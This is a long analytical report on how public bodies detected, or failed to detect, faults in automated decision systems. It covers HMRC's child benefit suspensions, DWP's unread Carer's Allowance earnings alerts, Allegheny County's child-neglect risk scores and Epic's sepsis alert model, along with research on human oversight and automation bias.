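HMRC argues that it corrected the process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. By mid-November it had run the simplified PAYE check on the open cases, automatically reinstated 5,327 payments, and completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants. It had completed 93% by the end of December. It also set up a dedicated phone team, apologised, gave people four more weeks to send evidence, and backdated the payments it restored. This was faster than most agencies that discover a fault of this size. But the two to four weeks start in October, when the problem became hard to miss, and eligible people had been losing money since August.

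HMRC also estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. This is less than the £128 million it originally assumed for the first year, but still a lot for an exercise that it halted after three months, and the National Audit Office accepts that the savings are significant. The savings are a good argument for using travel data, but they do little to justify moving the employment check, because nearly all the people who had emigrated would still have been on the list after HMRC had removed those with jobs in Britain. The check would have taken up staff time, but HMRC then had to use a good deal of that time to answer calls and reopen payments.

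### The relaunch at 50 cases a week

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new enquiries a week. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. HMRC raised the cap to 100 a week in the second half of April.

Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments. If they do not reply, HMRC suspends the payments and allows another month before deciding. Some people who have left the country will probably be paid for a few weeks longer as a result, but eligible families matched by mistake no longer lose money if they reply in time.

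HMRC has restored the PAYE check at the start of the process. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC removes cases in which the child was born after the absence. It now asks for two items of evidence instead of four, and has accepted documents online since April. It sends the long questionnaire only to people whose first reply suggests that the withdrawal agreement may cover them.

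A cap limits the harm from an undiscovered fault. At 50 a week, HMRC would have made about 550 suspensions in the eleven weeks before it noticed the problem in 2025. But a cap also makes a fault harder to detect from incoming calls, which is how the 2025 error came to light, since 13% of 550 open enquiries is only about 70 calls a week. The full quality checks and the calls to claimants make up for this because they look for errors directly and don't depend on many people ringing in.

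A fault that affects one group can also go unnoticed in a small sample. HMRC's director general for customer strategy, Jonathan Athow, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem with the Irish border. His explanation is only partly convincing, because 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the rollout (90%) were eligible. A similar proportion in the pilot would have stood out even among 140 cases if someone had counted them separately. HMRC now excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland. At first it also excluded those who travelled elsewhere, but it brought them back in April because they were ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the UK.

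By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries in the relaunched exercise. At 100 a week it would have opened about 1,800, so it must have sped up considerably. It has since moved the exercise into normal operation. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases it had closed by late July involved ineligible people, compared with 39% in the first rollout. That share may well rise, because in 2025 HMRC tended to close eligible people's cases first.

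### Parliament's response

In November 2025, the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called the removal of the check a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reports that when the National Audit Office published its findings the following June, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, praised the idea but described the first rollout as "poorly managed" and "deeply distressing" for the families. His committee invited evidence until 3 July for its own inquiry into how government can manage the risks of trying new methods against fraud (Public Accounts Committee, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026).

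Marks told the Treasury Committee on 2 September that HMRC would carry out all the auditors' recommendations. One is to reassess the risks, costs and benefits of an exercise when the planned staff are not available. Another is to monitor claimants' experience alongside the savings.

He also expected the exercise to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC and the Home Office are discussing whether to look further back in the travel records again, this time with safeguards against flagging absences that predate the claim.

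## British carers' benefit: automatic earnings alerts that staff did not open

HMRC had to work out from a rise in phone calls that its child benefit checks were going wrong. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had far better information about Carer's Allowance. From autumn 2018, it received automatic alerts from tax records when a carer seemed to be earning too much to qualify. For years DWP investigated only about half of these cases, because that was enough to meet a savings target. Meanwhile, some carers unknowingly ran up debts of thousands of pounds.

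### One pound over the limit

Carer's Allowance goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. About a million people received it in 2024-25, and it now pays £86.45 a week, according to the National Audit Office's *Update on Carer's Allowance*. Carers can also do paid work if their weekly earnings, after tax and certain expenses, stay within a limit. Anyone who earns a penny more loses the whole payment for that week.

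In 2024-25 the weekly earnings limit was £151 and the benefit was £81.90 a week. A carer who earned £152 every week would have been £52 over the limit across the year, but would have owed DWP 52 × £81.90, or about £4,259. Each month of delay adds about £355. If DWP had contacted this carer after four weeks, the debt would have been £328, and the carer could have cut their hours slightly or stopped claiming.

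DWP can also add a £50 penalty if it thinks a claimant was negligent. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that 46% of all such penalties DWP issued in 2024-25 went to people on Carer's Allowance, a fairly small benefit. Liz Sayce, a former head of the charity Disability Rights UK, led the review at the government's request.

### What happened to an alert

DWP's Verify Earnings and Pensions Service uses the wage reports that employers send HMRC each payday to produce an alert when a carer's pay goes above the limit. An alert does not prove an overpayment, so someone has to check it. The carer may have expenses that bring the figure down, or may already have told DWP about the change.

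According to the National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024), DWP received about 1.9 million alerts for 2022-23 and prioritised 386,000 of them. It grouped alerts about the same person, which left 107,500 cases for staff to investigate. Staff investigated 50,000 and found or prevented an overpayment in 12,600.

An algorithm selected the next case for a member of staff based on whether the alert concerned a carer's first pay or pay above the limit, and how often the employer paid the carer. It did not factor in the amount over the limit. DWP said this was because any excess ends entitlement for the week, which is true. But the ranking also left out how long the carer had been over the limit, which largely determines the size of the debt.

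If nobody opened a case within 187 days, the software deleted it. A new alert about the same carer restarted the 187 days, so the case of someone who was over the limit month after month could stay in the queue without ever reaching the top. Sayce heard of one alert that had been in the queue for more than five years. When a caseworker opened a case, they checked the carer's earnings as far back as 2019, so a single recent payslip could lead to a demand covering several years.

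DWP's software regularly deleted old cases from the queue, which also hid the overload. In New Zealand, by contrast, unprocessed benefit forms piled up until the backlog was obvious.

### Why half was enough

The National Audit Office's figures show how many cases DWP investigated each year.

| Year | Cases available | Share investigated | Share of investigations that found or prevented an overpayment |
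|---|---|---|---|
| 2018-19 | 125,900 | 9% | 39% |
| 2019-20 | 91,100 | 39% | 38% |
| 2020-21 | 73,400 | 52% | 19% |
| 2021-22 | 95,700 | 48% | 29% |
| 2022-23 | 107,500 | 47% | 25% |
| 2023-24 (nine months) | 67,200 | 52% | 30% |

DWP managers decided what share of the alerts staff would process. The department's business case presented the service as a way to save money on fraud and error, and funded enough staff to process about half of the alerts. DWP's counter-fraud directorate approved the case and the Treasury signed it off. In July 2024 the government's internal auditors confirmed that DWP had set staffing to meet the savings target, and that examining half was sufficient. The people responsible for Carer's Allowance policy had little involvement, and the business case did not cover what would happen to carers whose alerts went unread.

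By its own measure, the service saved an estimated £36.5 million in 2023-24, or £15.71 for every pound spent, against a target of £23 million. This ought to have been an argument for hiring more people. In 2022-23, investigating 50,000 cases cost £2.17 million, or about £43 each. At that price, DWP could have investigated the other 57,400 cases for about £2.5 million. If a quarter of them had involved an overpayment, as in the cases it did investigate, DWP would have found or prevented roughly 14,000 more overpayments.

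Sayce found good reason to doubt that the algorithm put the cases most likely to involve an overpayment first, as it was supposed to, so the unread cases may have been just as likely to involve one. In 2024-25 DWP processed 76% of alerts, and the proportion of investigations that found or prevented an overpayment stayed about the same. If the ranking had worked, that proportion should have fallen as staff went further down the list.

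Existing debts kept growing. In 2023-24 DWP identified 3,386 new overpayments of more than £3,000, including 339 of more than £10,000. Total outstanding debt rose from £150 million in 2018-19 to £252 million in 2023-24, and the number of people who owed money rose from about 80,000 to 137,000. These figures include debts with other causes, such as carers not reporting that they had stopped providing care, but earnings accounted for more than half of the new cases every year. Between 2019 and 2024, DWP detected earnings-related overpayments to one in five carers who also had paid jobs.

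The unread alerts may even have done some harm, because DWP told new claimants, partly to deter fraud, that it received their earnings data from HMRC. Some carers reasonably expected to hear quickly if anything was wrong, so they took silence to mean that they were within the rules.

### Warnings from 2018 to 2024

DWP had neglected earnings data before. Sayce reports that an earlier matching system identified about 3,220 cases a month worth investigating between 2016 and 2018, but managers asked the team to look at only 380 of them. A whistleblower told DWP's permanent secretary, its most senior official, that long-running problems with the benefit remained unresolved. MPs were also worried, and the National Audit Office's *Investigation into overpayments of Carer's Allowance* followed in April 2019.

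The House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee held its own inquiry. The permanent secretary told it that the new service would "give that alert straight away" and could prevent some overpayments. In its August 2019 report, the committee called for wide-ranging changes and asked DWP to consider, case by case, whether its own failings made a debt not worth pursuing. DWP replied that it had allocated enough money and staff to make the best use of the alerts. It investigated 39% of the available cases that financial year.

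Some improvements followed, such as clearer letters, but Sayce told MPs that there was no overall plan and that nobody senior was tracking progress (Work and Pensions Committee, *Carers benefits beyond the Sayce Review*, 2026). When she asked DWP for the four internal audit reports on the subject since 2016, it could find only two.

Outside pressure finally prompted DWP to act. Centre for Care (2025), a British research centre, credits Patrick Butler's reporting in the Guardian with exposing the scale of the debts and prompting the review. During 2024 the committee reopened the subject, the charity Carers UK asked the National Audit Office to investigate again, and the permanent secretary asked the internal auditors why DWP was examining only half of the alerts. That autumn's Budget, about five and a half years after the auditors' first report, included money to examine all of them in 2025-26.

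DWP received the data promptly and its leaders had chosen how much of it to use, so in one sense it had no detection problem. But an alert had no effect for an individual carer until a caseworker opened it. Hospital staff sometimes stop responding to alerts because too many are false, whereas most of DWP's unread alerts never reached anyone who could decide to ignore them.

### The rule staff applied when they did open an alert

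DWP was also judging many carers' earnings by the wrong rule, so reading every alert would not have been enough. Regulations from 1996 allow it to average earnings that go up and down over a regular cycle of work, over five weeks, or over another period that gives a more accurate figure. When the limit was £151 a week, a carer who earned £130 a week for four weeks and £200 in the fifth had average earnings of £144, so averaging let them keep their benefit. Without it, they lost £81.90 for the fifth week.

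In 2020 DWP gave its staff unpublished guidance that made averaging earnings almost impossible. Staff told Sayce they had never had a qualifying case, or saw one "once in a blue moon", and the team handling the earnings alerts did not routinely average earnings. Decision-makers had raised concerns before the guidance took effect. Sayce concluded that the guidance was inconsistent with the regulations and that DWP seemed to have introduced it without testing it or consulting its policy or legal teams more widely.

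The Department for Work and Pensions has since also accepted, in its response, that from 2015 until summer 2025 its guidance did not reflect the law. As with Robodebt, tribunals had sometimes ruled against the department, and it did not appeal some of those rulings because a higher tribunal might have made them binding in other cases.

A faster service using this guidance would have kept debts smaller, but it would also have told some carers sooner, and wrongly, that they owed money.

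### The department's defence

DWP told the National Audit Office that it staffed this work with the money the Treasury provided, and that investigating more cases would have meant taking staff from other parts of the business. It had other urgent work. During the pandemic it moved staff from Carer's Allowance to process a surge in new Universal Credit claims, and over the previous decade it had introduced several much larger benefits. Three-quarters of the investigations in 2022-23 found no overpayment, so each additional one had a fairly low chance of helping anyone.

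These constraints explain the pandemic years better than the later ones. The service beat its savings target from 2021-22 onwards, and it employed only about 60 to 70 people. DWP could have made a strong financial case for doubling the team, even without counting the benefit to carers.

DWP also points out that the law requires claimants to report changes that affect their entitlement. It reminds them on the claim form, on the government website and in a letter every year, and it describes the HMRC data as a "second line of defence". Sayce partly agreed. She did not think a debt should be cancelled just because DWP had been slow to read an alert, since the carer still had a duty to report.

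Carers can only report a breach they recognise. The website told carers that DWP might average their earnings, but not over what period, and many assumed it would be a year. One carer rang eight or nine times and got different answers. Sayce therefore recommended cancelling debts where the unclear rules had left carers unable to comply. This seems a fair limit, although it offers little to someone who understood the rules, made a mistake, and heard about it three years later.

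Some evidence indicates that the alerts helped even at half capacity. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019-20 to £988 in 2023-24, which suggests that DWP was finding overpayments earlier. Carers UK notes that DWP credits the service for a fall in the benefit's overall rate of fraud and error, from 5.2% in 2020 to 3.9% in 2025, but says the rate could have fallen much further if DWP had acted on more of the alerts.

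### Reassessing 200,000 cases

In November 2025 the government accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations in full or in part. DWP began reassessing old cases on 13 April 2026. It expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, with £75 million set aside over three years, according to UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026). DWP no longer holds the records for some of the oldest cases, so those carers will have to apply through an online form that it planned to open in late 2026. The reassessment covers only the averaging of earnings. The charity Contact points out that it excludes carers whose debts arose because DWP wrongly rejected their expenses.

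DWP kept collecting in the meantime. The Work and Pensions Committee's chair, Debbie Abrahams, complained in a March letter, *Carers Allowance* (2026), that carers were still receiving repayment demands based on the discredited guidance. She asked whether DWP had weighed the cost of issuing demands it might later have to cancel. The minister responsible, Stephen Timms, had chaired the committee when it pressed DWP about these debts in 2024. He said DWP had to balance fairness to carers against its duty to taxpayers.

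It is not entirely clear whether staff now examine every alert. Sayce told MPs on 4 March 2026 that DWP had cleared the backlog and was committed to looking at 100% of alerts. Six weeks later, in Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance Overpayments Debate* (2026), Timms said more cautiously that DWP had "reduced" the backlog and wanted to follow up all the alerts "in future". Sayce no longer had a formal role by then, so the minister's account is probably safer to rely on. The National Audit Office plans to report this winter on whether DWP is bringing the overpayments under control.

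The earnings limit rose to £196 in April 2025 and £204 a year later, and will now rise with the minimum wage. A routine pay rise is therefore less likely to push someone over it, which should reduce the number of alerts that matter. DWP has also tried texting carers as soon as an alert arrives. In a 2024 pilot, it sent about 3,500 messages and identified some 2,500 overpayments. DWP found that version too labour-intensive but has continued to test others. The government also wants to replace the sudden loss of benefit with a gradual reduction, which would make a late alert much less costly, but this will take years.

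### A model for choosing Universal Credit claims

DWP is now running a live test of a machine-learning model, software that learns patterns from past cases, to help choose which Universal Credit claims staff should review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments at 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26, or £6.7 billion, so choosing the right claims could save a lot of money.

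The carers' algorithm had the same basic job, and for years nobody seems to have noticed that its ranking might be adding little. DWP can check the new model against the random sample of Universal Credit claims it already examines to estimate fraud and error. If the claims the model selects are wrong no more often than those in the sample, the model is not helping. The sample also includes claims that the model passes over.

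DWP has promised MPs statistics on the carers' reassessment every six months. The most useful figures on the model would be the error rates in selected and randomly chosen claims, broken down by type of claimant, and the number of selected claims that staff have not yet opened.

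## Child welfare screening in Pennsylvania: workers faced with wrong risk scores

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, consider every report of child neglect, whereas about half of the cases raised by earnings alerts at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions never reached a caseworker. A computer's risk score is only one of the things the Allegheny staff look at, and for more than two years some of those scores were wrong. Workers often judged the cases well anyway, but this did not fix the tool, which kept producing wrong scores.

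### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports a child to the hotline, a call screener takes the details, looks up the family's records and runs the tool to get a risk score. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The work takes 30 to 60 minutes per report, according to DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017, and about three-quarters concerned matters such as neglect, truancy or parents' drug use, which the county may choose not to investigate. State law requires it to investigate reports of abuse, whatever the score.

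The score runs from 1 to 20. The original version predicted whether each child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. The predictions drew on more than 100 facts about the family from sources such as child welfare, jail and mental health records. The screener saw only the highest score. If one child scored 12 for foster care and 15 for another report, and a sibling scored 7 and 11, the screen showed 15, with no explanation.

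A foster care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag, but a supervisor could still decline to investigate. Over two years the county investigated only 61% of flagged reports. The investigators who visit families never see the score.

### What workers did with the wrong scores

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool's input data. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had a short one or none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

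Their data covered the tool's first 17 months, to December 2017, and the 19 months before it. They left out reports that had no score, that the county had to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. In a later analysis with almost the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) indicate that only about 10% of the scores that should have produced a flag were off by more than five points.

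Workers considered more than the displayed score when deciding which reports to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only around 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, the two rates would have been similar. The findings of the investigations supported the workers' choices. Investigators accepted more than half of the families in the first group for services, compared with 15% in the second.

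Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those that should not have been flagged. They did take the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have earned a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

This evidence does not prove that workers recognised wrong scores. A screener who listened to the caller and read the file would investigate riskier families more often whatever the score, and families with scores that were too low tended to be riskier. The errors were also not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from the features of a case. Neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault.

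The 2022 analysis still found strong evidence that workers avoided overlooking high-risk children when the score was too low. The evidence on mistaken flags is much weaker because there were only 41 of them, and chance could easily explain the gap between 57% and 66%. In the later analysis, workers even seemed more inclined to investigate when a mistaken flag appeared, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services.

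Workers' discretion also reduced a racial gap in the tool's recommendations. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that if the county had investigated the reports with the highest scores, it would have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports. Workers investigated 62% and 53%, respectively. The county says it would never let the tool decide alone, and its director of human services called similar research from Carnegie Mellon University a "hypothetical scenario".

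### More than two years of errors

In 2022 the county confirmed that the tool had sometimes shown wrong scores for more than two years and said it had fixed the problem (Associated Press, *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022). A later research summary by Allegheny County DHS (2024) says the fault occurred in the tool's first year. The longer period seems more likely, because the researchers treat the errors as present throughout their 17 months of data. The original version was used for only about 27 months, so the fault may have lasted for most of that time.

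It is unclear how the fault was discovered. De-Arteaga and colleagues write only that someone discovered it some time after launch, and in a later paper they credit the county. Without a date for the discovery, it is impossible to tell how much of the two years was spent detecting the fault and how much responding to it.

Call screeners saw early signs that something might be wrong. An outside evaluator surveyed them in September 2016 and February 2017. Nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. When this happened, they told a supervisor, checked the records or contacted technical staff. The survey was small because the county has only about two dozen screeners, and some of the scores they doubted were probably correct. Others may have come from two separate faults in clients' identification numbers, which the county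 fixed in November 2016. Even so, complaints from most users of a new tool are a good reason to recalculate a few hundred scores.

The county had tested the tool before launch. Researchers ran old cases through the county's system and their own, and checked that the scores matched. During a live call, however, some information was still in temporary tables, and according to the 2019 document, parts of the program looked for it in the final tables, where it would arrive only later. The test could not have revealed this mistake because the records of old cases were already complete. DHS does not say that the mistake caused the zeros in the study, but this kind of mistake would produce them.

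DHS also admitted that its original quality checks were "not sufficient to properly monitor" the tool. The checks included no automatic warning for unusual incoming data, so analysts had to notice it themselves. Tracing a suspected error took a long time because the system had saved too few intermediate calculations.

Overload caused another failure in late 2017. With more calls and fewer staff, screeners stopped following the full procedure and sorted reports into three piles by how serious they sounded. They ran the tool on the least serious pile later, sometimes after a week or two, and some of those reports had high scores. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and DHS had no monitoring that would have shown it. DHS wrote, "we were lucky to catch the issue at all". It then gave the screeners extra support and created a way for supervisors to track how long each report waits for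 a score and a decision.

### Override rates as an alert

A worker who overrides a wrong score may make the right decision for that family, but the override doesn't fix the tool that will score the next one. The county can learn of the fault from overrides only if someone counts them, reads the workers' reasons and considers whether the software is at fault.

Counting alone would probably not have been enough to reveal the fault. In the study, supervisors declined to investigate 34% of flagged reports and 43% of those flagged by mistake. Workers investigated about 30% of reports with scores of 11 to 15, or 60% when the score was too low. The table applies these rates to 1,000 reports of each kind to estimate how much a fault would change the totals.

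| Wrong scores per 1,000 reports | Flagged reports not investigated | Reports scoring 11 to 15 investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 340 | 300 |
| 40 | 344 | 312 |
| 200 | 358 | 360 |
| 500 | 385 | 450 |

Chance alone would often move either total by 15 and sometimes by 30. If a fifth of the flags were mistaken, a manager who watched only rejected flags would see nothing unusual. If the same share of scores were too low, there would be 60 more investigations, which is much easier to notice.

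Supervisors had to document a decision to reject a flag, and DHS reviewed those decisions. But the fault often removed flags that should have been there, so it would have been more useful to record when workers investigated reports with low scores. Those decisions needed no special approval, and to DHS they looked like ordinary discretion.

Even a good count of overrides shows a jump only if the tool worked properly beforehand. The zeros were probably there from the first day, in which case the override rate would have looked normal because nobody had seen a different one.

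A high override rate can mean that the tool is wrong or that staff are underestimating the risk. In 2019 DHS said that staff rejected many flags because the children were older and the allegations did not sound like abuse or neglect. Hospital data showed that these children did face a higher risk of serious injury, so DHS had some reason to think its staff underestimated the danger. It was considering a "stronger approach" to make staff agree with the tool more often, but this pressure would also have made them less likely to correct a wrong score.

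The reasons workers give for overriding scores are therefore more useful than the override rate. A note like "The child is 16 and the complaint is about truancy" reflects a disagreement about what matters, but "The score seems to ignore three earlier reports" points to a broken data feed. Five notes like the second in a month should be enough to start a check.

Workers could write the second kind of note only if they knew what the tool had counted. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had shown the facts behind the score. They also warn that workers might have trusted a summary of those facts and stopped reading the original records.

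### Automation bias and Green's objection

The Allegheny result is better than much of the earlier research would suggest. Automation bias, or trusting a tool's output too much, can cause errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false warning. Pilots who stop checking their instruments because no warning has appeared risk the first kind, and ordering an unnecessary medical test because of a false warning is an example of the second. Time pressure and complicated tasks make automation bias worse. People can also ignore a useful tool after seeing it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

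People who monitor an algorithm may fail to correct its worst errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known argument against relying on such monitors. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who was supposed to catch the error. In a 2025 Financial Times article listed in Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Green added that overseers often have tight schedules and many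 cases to review.

Green wants to move the burden from the individual worker to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved. CDT's *Humans in the Loop* (2025) similarly argues that the most effective way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate.

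The Allegheny study is evidence against the more sweeping version of Green's first claim, because the workers did provide some real oversight. His worry about false security is better supported. In its 2024 summary, DHS cites the workers' response to the wrong scores as a sign that staff use the tool sensibly. That is a fair reading of the study, but the county launched the tool without knowing how staff would handle wrong scores and learned this only because of an accident. Green's proposal would have required some evidence in advance. It would not necessarily have prevented the fault, which arose in live data after a successful test, so an agency would also need to keep checking the tool after approval.

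### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest recent evidence that caseworkers can use a score well comes from a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; latest version February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a risk score from 1 to 20. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to disregard it.

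Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The teams with scores chose better which cases to investigate, focusing more on children who later proved to be at risk of harm and less on children in better health. They did this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of reconstructing a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

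The authors also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain because legal and practical obstacles prevented them from letting the algorithm decide for a third group of families, so they had to infer the result. The trial shows that people can add something to the scores of a working tool, but it did not test whether they would notice wrong scores.

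Caseworkers' explanations for disagreeing with a risk score may make a fault in the tool harder to notice. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context. This is often true, but it would sound just as convincing if the tool were broken. A team with a ready explanation for every odd score has little reason to report one. Similarly, New Zealand's benefit staff had no reason to escalate a complaint once they could say that the law required the suspension.

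### Information, time, authority and training

Allegheny's screeners could open the family's records directly, and the fault did not affect those records, so they could still find an earlier case when the tool's data wrongly showed zero. The British tax staff who suspended child benefit had almost no information except the flight match. However, in the evaluator's survey, more than 60% of Allegheny's screeners said they rarely or never searched further when the score was high. Some had already searched. Others thought it pointless because the score was based on the same data, which is a safe assumption only while the data feed works.

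They also usually had time to look, with up to an hour for each report. That can change quickly, as it did in late 2017. Colorado's teams had only minutes for each decision, but they divided the work, with one person looking up records while another took notes.

Workers' authority to override the tool also matters. In Allegheny, the hint of automation bias appeared where an override required a supervisor's approval. In interviews described in DHS's 2024 summary, some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Some also felt that managers discounted their feedback on the tool, which would discourage screeners from reporting a strange score.

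Training may be the hardest condition to maintain. The workers in the 2020 study had learned to assess reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well. The tool is now ten years old, so many of today's screeners have probably never done the job without it. The county could preserve the skill by having staff assess some reports before they see the score, which would also provide independent judgements to compare with the tool's.

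These explanations are plausible, but the study could not test them separately because the county never varied one condition while keeping the others the same.

### How the county uses the tool now

DHS replaced the original version in late 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains that the new version predicts only foster care placement. This version also leaves out benefit records and most of the mental health data, because these had changed since the developers built the original model.

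The tool now proposes a decision in some cases. By 2024, if a household with a child under 16 scored 18 to 20, the software showed a "high-risk" message instead of the number and set the default to an investigation. If a household scored 1 to 12 and all the children were at least seven, it showed a "low-risk" message and set the default to no investigation. Supervisors can change either default and regularly do.

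The low-risk rule is broader than it was in 2018, when it applied only to scores below 11 and children aged 12 or older, about 4% of reports. The rule makes a fault like the first one more dangerous, because zeros in the data would tend to lower the scores and the software would then propose closing more reports. But a supervisor who disagrees must now explicitly override the default. If DHS counts those overrides, it is more likely to notice scores that are too low than it was in 2016.

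In 2019 DHS described several safeguards. Managers received monthly quality reports, screeners could report scores that surprised them, and supervisors could see where cases were waiting. DHS was also developing software to raise an alert when the tool's input data changed significantly. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, confirms that staff still use the score alongside their own judgement. It lists the early evaluations and the ethical review, but does not mention the automatic alerts or any other continuing checks.

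## Sepsis warnings in American hospitals: false alarms and local testing

Hospital staff have much less time to assess a warning than Allegheny County's call screeners, who usually had up to an hour to weigh a risk score against a family's records. In many American hospitals, software recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and a nurse or doctor who is busy with other patients must decide whether to act on an alert. Most of these alerts are false alarms, and a hospital can find out how many only by testing the software on its own patients.

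Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's inflammatory response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that sepsis accounts for 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the US, and that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Treatment starts with antibiotics and fluids. It is hard to know whom to treat, because a fever or a racing pulse can have many other causes.

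### What an alert sets in motion

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record software from Epic Systems, which released its sepsis model in 2018. The model turns information in a patient's electronic record into a score from 0 to 100. According to Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher then at the University of Michigan, the score is meant to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system, used 6 for inpatients, and many others used 5 or 6.

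If the scores are accurate, a patient who scores 6 has a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time. Hospitals accept some false alarms to catch cases early.

After an alert, someone has to check the patient and decide whether infection is a likely explanation. They may order blood cultures, start antibiotics, or conclude that the patient needs nothing new. Hospitals also have to choose who gets the alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital system that sent alerts from a different model to nurses, who decided whether to involve a physician. Nurses open patients' charts often, but an emergency physician with 15 to 20 patients might not open the right chart in time to see the message.

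### The 2021 test at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues published what they described as its first independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared the model's scores with actual sepsis cases among 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The table shows the result at the hospital's threshold of 6. All the other entries can be calculated from the study's published totals.

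| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of stays without sepsis that trigger no alert, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. To judge how seriously to take an alert, a nurse needs a different measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right. Here it was 843 of 6,971, or 12%.

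A specificity of 83% sounds respectable, but it applies to a very large group. In 1,000 typical stays, 70 patients have sepsis and 930 do not. The model correctly raises an alert for 23 of the 70 (33%) and wrongly for 158 of the 930 (17%). That makes 181 alerts, or 18% of all stays, and 158 of them are false. In general:

share of alerts that are right = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

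If 2% of stays involved sepsis instead of 7%, only about one alert in 26 would be right. At 7%, even if the model caught every case, a specificity of 83% would leave more than two-thirds of its alerts false. Raising the specificity to 95% would make a third of the alerts right, even if the model still caught only a third of cases.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* also gives a negative predictive value of 95%, meaning that 95% of stays without an alert did not involve sepsis. That is only two percentage points above the 93% that software would have scored if it had never raised an alert.

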